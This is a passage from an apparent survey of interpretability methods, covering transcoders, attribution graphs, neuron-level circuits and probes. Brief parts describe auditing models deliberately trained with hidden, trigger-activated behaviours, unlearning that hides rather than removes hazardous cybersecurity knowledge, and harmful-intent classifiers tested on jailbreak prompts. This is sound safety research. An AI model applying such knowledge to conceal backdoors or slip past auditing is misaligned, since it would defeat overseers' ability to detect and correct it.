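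A circuit can also show what to remove from a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the kind of biased data described earlier for SCR, with only male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time. After a person removed the latents in the circuit that seemed irrelevant to profession, the classifier's answers matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54% of the time.

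### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

SAE latents are awkward to connect across an MLP block. A latent's direction usually involves a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so its effect on a latent after the block depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the block with a transcoder, which takes the block's input and predicts its output. It uses the same formulas as an SAE, but an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Since a transcoder's latents do the work of the block, no other non-linear step lies between a latent in one layer and the residual stream that later layers read. If latent s writes along direction d, and a later latent t reads along direction e, then at the same token position s directly adds

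z_s × (d · e)

to the reading of t. The value z_s depends on the input, while the dot product is the same for every input. With a value of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, s adds 1.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. They also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 compares numbers, for example when it has to complete a range of years with a later year.

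A transcoder for each layer tends to find the same feature again and again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The prediction for layer 3, for instance, is

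ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

where z₁ holds the latent values from layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions along which those latents write to layer 3. Training minimises the prediction errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. The chain of Copenhagen latents then collapsed into latents in layer 1.

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because of the extra directions. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on an H100 processor would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

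### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, this replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain individual outputs.

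To explain the output on one prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model for that prompt alone. It adds back the part of each MLP output that the features miss, as a fixed error. It also fixes the attention weights, and the divisors used to rescale activations, at the values the original model had on this prompt. The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, but only because of the added errors.

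With these quantities fixed, each latent's reading is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier latents and errors. Some contributions stay at one token position, and others pass through attention heads. The attribution graph has a node for each token, active latent, error and likely output token, and an edge for each contribution. The table uses invented numbers for a latent that promotes the word "Austin".

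| Source | Value | Weight | Contribution | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Latent that promotes names of capitals | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.6 | 15% |
| Another latent | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 5% |

The reading is the sum of the contributions, 3.6. The last column shows the absolute value of each contribution as a share of the total absolute value, 4.0. To find the influence of an earlier node, the method multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products. If latents for Dallas provide 60% of the input to the Texas latent, which has a 50% share, their influence through it is 60% of 50%, or 30%.

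Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Researchers then group nodes that play the same role on the prompt. When the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG)", three latents responded to "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three latents as one node. They grouped nodes by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

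The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The last step is to change the latents in that model and see whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

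In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The Texas latents and a group of latents that promotes names of capitals together activate latents for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model, the Texas latents became less active, the latents that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents that promote capitals instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

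In a more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but required larger changes.

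Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Cross-layer latents write to many layers, so researchers have to choose a layer at which the intervention ends. The intervention method guarantees that the direct effects up to that layer match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Setting latents to zero often changed the output too little, so they also had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values, which never happens in normal use.

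Another graph concerns planning. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", the probabilities of the final word changed, but only if they made the change at the line break. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

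### Random and highly influential latents as controls

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the state swap on a much larger scale in Gemma-2-2B. Their program measures each latent's activity on four or five related prompts and groups latents by the words where they are most active. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppress groups for the original city, state or capital and amplify the matching groups for the new one.

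As one control, they used random latents from outside these groups, with the same number in each layer. As another, they used the nodes with the most influence in the graph, matched for total influence. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the model recalculate attention after each change.

| Task | Swaps | Success, labelled groups | Success, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
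| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The most influential nodes did little better than random latents on the first two tasks, with success rates of 4.2% and 4.4%. So the labels identify latents with a specific effect, which influence alone doesn't. The program's groups also worked about as well as groups that people had labelled. In 49 swaps from another state to Texas, the program's groups succeeded 40 times and the human-labelled groups 38 times, compared with six for the most influential nodes and none for random latents.

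On three of the four tasks, the random latents suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but did not produce the new answer. Losing the original answer is therefore only weak evidence that researchers have found the right latents, although it is often mistaken for strong evidence.

The success rates count the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital groups. After a failure, Birardi and Paulo also searched for a better strength, and they did the same for the random latents. But amplifying latents that promote "Austin" can produce "Austin" without any step through Texas. The results therefore support the labels more strongly than they support the two-step explanation. Swapping only the state is a more relevant test of that explanation.

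### How much of the computation a graph covers

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The best score is 1, unlike for completeness as Marks and colleagues define it. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens entirely through latents.

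The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because the explained shares of input multiply from step to step. If every node in a three-step chain gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens, completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51.

Several groups have reproduced the method. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents and graphs, lists independent versions that reproduced many of the original findings, including Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) releases software for training cross-layer transcoders and applies it to GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

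| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder, one prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| The same prompt, a transcoder for each layer (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Dallas prompt, 458 latents grouped by program (Birardi and Paulo) | 0.83 | 0.53 |
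| Gemma-2-2B, Dallas prompt, 21 latents grouped by hand (Birardi and Paulo) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The models and prompts differ between rows, and everything outside the groups counts as unexplained in the last two, so the rows aren't a ranking. The 21 latents are closer to what a person would read as the explanation, but they carry less than a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

Most of the difference between the first two rows may come from path length. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a transcoder for each layer. Given the completeness scores in the table, paths of these lengths would have replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40. So shorter paths raise the score whether or not the original model takes fewer steps.

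The scores also don't measure whether anyone learns something from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these describe only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled capital letters and spacing, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. The transcoder probably handles such text badly because it saw so little of it in training. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often concerns unusual inputs.

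A graph built with fixed attention weights doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph contains only an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

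The same problem arose when Haiku had to choose the year in which World War II ended from three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a latent that is active after the letter B on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. Circuits of weight subcomponents, described earlier, can include the weights that determine attention.

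Graphs normally include only active latents, but an output can also depend on a latent that something else has switched off. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan needs to include these inactive latents. Researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this comparison only works if someone already suspects what is missing.

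Labels can be wrong too. Researchers can rarely check a latent on every relevant input, but in simple addition they can test all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. This check showed that a latent they had labeled as responding to any sum ending in 5 actually responds to pairs in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

A graph also describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, because each latent for saying "during" covered only some contexts. Two graphs may therefore contain different latents even if the model does the same thing on both prompts.

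The fixed weights between latents don't depend on the prompt, but many of the largest ones connect latents that were never active together in a large sample of text, so those connections probably do nothing. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these, but it can also remove real connections through which one latent keeps another inactive. The fixed weights were easier to understand for addition problems, where the team could look only at weights between latents that respond to the 10,000 problems.

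### The same output through different steps

A transcoder could also predict every MLP output correctly while using different steps from the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with a network that calculates the absolute value of each number in a list separately. If the list (1, 1, 1) is very common in the training data, a transcoder can reduce its active latents from three to one by using a single latent for the whole list. Its output is still correct, but it has memorised the answer for that list instead of calculating each absolute value as the network does.

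Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to removing intermediate steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a small logical network whose real circuit is known. For example, suppose layer 1 of a network calculates "a and b", and layer 2 combines the result with c to get "a and b and c". A transcoder that follows these steps has two latents active when a, b and c are all true.

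A cross-layer transcoder can do this with only one latent active at a time. One layer-1 latent detects "a and b and c" and writes the correct outputs for both layers. Another detects "a and b but not c" and writes only the output for layer 1. The outputs are still correct and fewer latents are active, so the sparsity penalty favours this version. But the graph then shows a, b and c leading directly to the final result, without the intermediate step. The work also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

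This tendency is no reason to doubt the step through Texas in the Dallas example, since it removes steps rather than adding them. But the direct route from Dallas to "Austin" could partly be an artifact of the transcoder, and that would be hard to tell from the graph alone.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by changing latents in the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second latent of removing the first from the original model. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others, at least over the short distance tested.

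They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After several layers, the effects differed much more, especially in size. With larger dictionaries, the directions matched slightly less well and the sizes much less well, although these dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

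The successful interventions in the case studies are compatible with these results because they were easier tests. The researchers usually changed several latents at once, checked only whether other latents became more or less active, and chose the layer range with the largest effect. The graphs make far more detailed predictions than these tests checked, and many of those predictions are probably wrong.

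### Image models

In vision models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Averaged across layers, the transcoders usually explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders preserved classification accuracy when done only in the later layers, or when done in all layers but only for the token that summarises the image.

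The team then divided the model's final representation into contributions from the 12 layers. The four largest contributions were enough to recover the original accuracy, and removing the largest lowered accuracy substantially. These contributions show which layers are important, but they don't explain a classification in terms of particular latents.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds full attribution graphs for FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise over several steps. The paper's transcoders also take the step number as an input, because the activations change as the noise disappears. Each graph explains one latent at one image position and one step, and can have about 10,000 nodes before the researchers merge positions.

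The researchers built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable explanation, whether or not the later test succeeded. For ten of the experiments, people compared original and edited images without knowing which edit had been applied. In one experiment, the researchers tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour even when the prompt asked for another. For the same total change, editing latents chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than editing the target latent alone. It also destroyed the object less often than editing latents chosen because they were active at the same time as the target.

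This is evidence that the connections in a graph contain information that activity alone does not. But the graphs leave out the last 41 of the model's 57 blocks, so they can't show how a latent's effect becomes part of the image.

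## The same tests applied to individual neurons

An attribution graph built from a model's own neurons has no error nodes and doesn't require training a dictionary. Most researchers had ruled out this approach because neurons looked polysemantic and seemed to produce much larger circuits than latents. Several studies in 2026 retested both beliefs on newer models.

### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents on subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues closed this gap on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B by making two changes.

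One change was to measure neuron values before the down-projection, the step that adds up the neurons' contributions to produce the MLP block's output. Earlier comparisons used the entries of that output. Suppose two neurons have the output vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), and only the first is active, with a value of 1. The sum is (3, 4), so both entries change even though only one neuron is active. Circuits of neuron values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

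The other change is a better estimate of how much each neuron matters. Marks and colleagues averaged slopes at ten points, which can be inaccurate in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a constant. In most current models, the neurons are gated, so a neuron's value a depends on two separate readings of the residual stream, g and u:

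a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × s(g)

The function s maps g to a value between 0 and 1. At g = −1.28 the SiLU curve is flat, so a method that relies on the slope gives g no credit, even though SiLU(g) is −0.28. RelP fixes s(g) at its current value of 0.22 and credits g with −1.28 × 0.22, which is the correct −0.28. RelP also halves the credit wherever two quantities are multiplied. If a neuron's value is 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its slope gives each a credit of 6, or 12 in total. Halving these credits brings the total to 6.

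With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. RelP also needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for the older method. But the connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

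Subject-verb agreement is also an easy task, with four sentence patterns and an answer that depends on one property of the subject. For a harder task, the team asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other state capitals. Changing the values of any group except the one for the word "state" changed the model's top answer.

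One neuron in layer 23 is active on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The team varied its value between zero and twice the normal level on 50 similar questions. For most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So a single neuron can have a large and specific effect without being pushed far outside its usual range. The readable account of the circuit still leaves out the other 234 neurons.

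### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If neurons are this useful, transcoders may already be learning copies of them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders. Large positive and large negative values of a gated neuron add opposite vectors to the residual stream, so the study treats each sign, or pole, as a separate unit. A latent counts as a copy if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

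The table shows the results for transcoders with about 262,000 latents, two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Share of latents that copy a neuron | Share of latent activations due to copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The first share rises partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. Copies are much rarer in early layers.

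The remaining latents seem to depend more on training than on the model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 latents twice, about 9,800 latents appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 appeared in both runs, and about half were copies. In one kind of transcoder, latents that weren't copies stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. This may explain much of the disagreement between runs that Paulo and Belrose found.

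Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how small changes in the block's input affect its output and the transcoder's output. The similarity was only about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the copies alone, and about 0.05 for the other latents. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the latents matching those neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

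These results don't prove that a neuron represents one feature. An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a transcoder can imitate the block efficiently by copying its most active neurons, whatever they represent. The copies were active only about a third as often as the original neurons, so a transcoder may keep the clearer part of a neuron's activity and drop the rest. In a test where a language model had to assign a passage to one of two units, the model did about as well with neurons as with latents on their strongest activations, but worse with neurons across their full range.

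Transcoders kept an advantage on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", classifiers using neurons were almost perfect (AUROC 0.988). But the texts that most strongly activated the chosen neurons almost never contained the phrase, while the texts that most strongly activated the transcoder latents contained it in 75.6% of cases. The neurons evidently separated the examples by some related property. Gemma 3 4B also represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses these combinations.

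Replacing the MLP blocks gave a mixed result too. Keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons in each layer did worse than using transcoders until the researchers trained a linear map to correct the output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although each block's output was reconstructed less accurately. Much of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on predictions. However, the correction meant that this use of neurons required some training.

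### The dispute over superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in early studies. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-authored *Zoom In* and OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, so the essay is partly self-criticism.

*Zoom In* described information about cars spread across neurons that detect dogs, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

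The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier in that study. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features, at the same size and on the same training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars, while those in larger versions covered particular kinds of car. If lack of room forced neurons to combine unrelated concepts, the smaller versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures.

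For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Much of the remaining mixture comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role spreads to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

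These percentages come from preliminary audits, and they depend on what counts as one function. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The percentages also depend on the threshold below which researchers ignore activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and treats the 90% as a rough guide. Blind ratings with fixed rules, which researchers have used to compare neurons with latents, would be stronger evidence.

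Even if the figure is right, it would not settle whether language models use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, features could lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, even though the network had enough dimensions to represent every feature without superposition.

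Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, but the residual stream has only 2,560 dimensions. Even if every neuron had one meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap in the residual stream, and the interference would affect later layers. Cammarata's argument therefore applies mainly to the claim that single neurons represent unrelated concepts, and less to the residual stream, where researchers have trained many SAEs.

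Some evidence from image models favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons in the image classifier AlexNet. AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mess to older architectures, so both results could be right. Colin and colleagues' experiments also favoured combinations of neurons, but they too used fairly old networks.

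### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 most strongly active and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this increase would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

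The team then looked at which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron has a mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way, so this standard differs from asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike.

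AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and then wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE latents, random text makes this test easy, because a description that is too broad can still pass.

In the first of two harder tests, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the second, a model used the description to write new text, and some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both tests concern strong activations, where the team found that neurons have most of their influence. They provide much less evidence about weak activations.

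The loss figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up in every model family that doesn't use mixture-of-experts.

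| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, this comes to about 4,600 neurons in each of 62 layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski could keep far fewer because they trained a correction and did not set the same limit on the loss. A circuit for one answer can also be much smaller than the set of neurons needed to preserve the whole prediction, as with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, so short explanations of particular outputs may still be possible. But it is unlikely that anyone could explain everything a large model does on one token by reading a list of this many neurons.

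The 92.2% also excludes the shared expert, which processes every token in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Goodfire left it intact. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai's calculation. When the team ranked all of the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit, which is still a smaller share than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

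Routing may make the experts' neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends one expert only numbers, even a neuron with no particular preference will have all its strongest activations on numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The team hasn't run this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect there could be smaller.

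### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on whether researchers examine its inputs or its outputs. Most descriptions cover the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme, looks at what the neuron adds to the residual stream through its output vector.

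To read these vectors, they use the J-lens, or Jacobian lens. A simpler method, described earlier for SAE latents, multiplies a vector w by the model's final matrix U to find the tokens it promotes. This ignores what the layers in between do to w. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. In outline, the J-lens uses such a table, J, to approximate the effect of the later layers:

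simple method: token scores = Uw

J-lens: token scores = UJw

The result is a list of tokens, so it is easiest to read when a neuron's effect corresponds to a word. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on using the lens with Claude, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Shone and Dunlap used the lens to revisit three objections to neurons. The most familiar is that one neuron responds to unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

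This claim is weaker than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because it concerns only what a neuron contributes on one occasion. The "John" neuron doesn't distinguish the program from the evangelist. Explaining how the model identifies which John the text is about would require other neurons.

Another objection is that models may represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes sense because all layers add to the same residual stream.

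The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But they argue that the fact is still readable, because these neurons generally represented concepts related to it. Being related to a fact is a loose standard, however. Neurons for France, cities and capitals would all be related to the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but listing them doesn't explain how the model combines them.

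### Detecting, steering and auditing

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Without labelled examples, they used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them and the tokens they promote according to the J-lens.

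These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered the model about as well as adding a vector from a trained method. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour.

Neurons have another advantage for auditing, because fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's weights but keeps the same neurons, so researchers can compare each one before and after. An SAE or transcoder trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one less well. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, such as one that appears only after a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours and suggested that fine-tuning mostly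 reuses functions that neurons already had.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Examining the neurons helped them see how a model had come to give wrong answers, which they could not learn from its accuracy on the test questions.

### Unusual inputs and complex behaviour

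How clean neurons look may depend on the texts used to test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that explanations matter most where a model does something new or unexpected. It calls for tests on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt.

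This demand is reasonable because a neuron's description comes mainly from texts that activate it strongly, while the model's response to an unusual prompt may depend on weak activations or unfamiliar combinations of them. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's response to a disguised malware request. A neuron graph for text like that would have no error nodes, but the neurons' usual descriptions might not apply.

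Like attribution graphs, neuron circuits don't explain why a model attends to one word rather than another, because RelP also fixes the attention weights. Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave the attention heads unexplained.

Arora and colleagues say their main limitation is the number of neurons. A reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers need reliable ways to group them and describe the groups.

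## Comparisons with simpler tools on practical tasks

A decomposition that finds the features a network uses should help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model answer in French. If a dictionary contains the right latent for a task, using it should work at least as well as a simpler method that starts from the same information.

The usual simple method for detecting a concept is a linear probe on the original activation. An SAE calculates its latents from that same activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can help only by arranging the information so that a classifier needs fewer examples or is less likely to learn the wrong pattern. If they don't help, the SAE may have missed the concept, the network may not represent it as one feature, or good features may make little difference to the task.

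### Harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs before it ran such a test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the test in a March 2025 Alignment Forum post. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe can learn spurious correlations, patterns that accompany the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The team expected a classifier limited to a few SAE latents to learn fewer spurious correlations and therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

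The classifiers learned from about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked only an innocent question about it, such as how many words it had. The test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that the classifiers had not seen.

On these prompts the linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers that used several latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but got worse on unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe's performance hardly dropped. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

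Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUROC less than 0.003 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. It is also possible that Gemma has no single feature for harmful intent, and that the linear probe combined many related ones.

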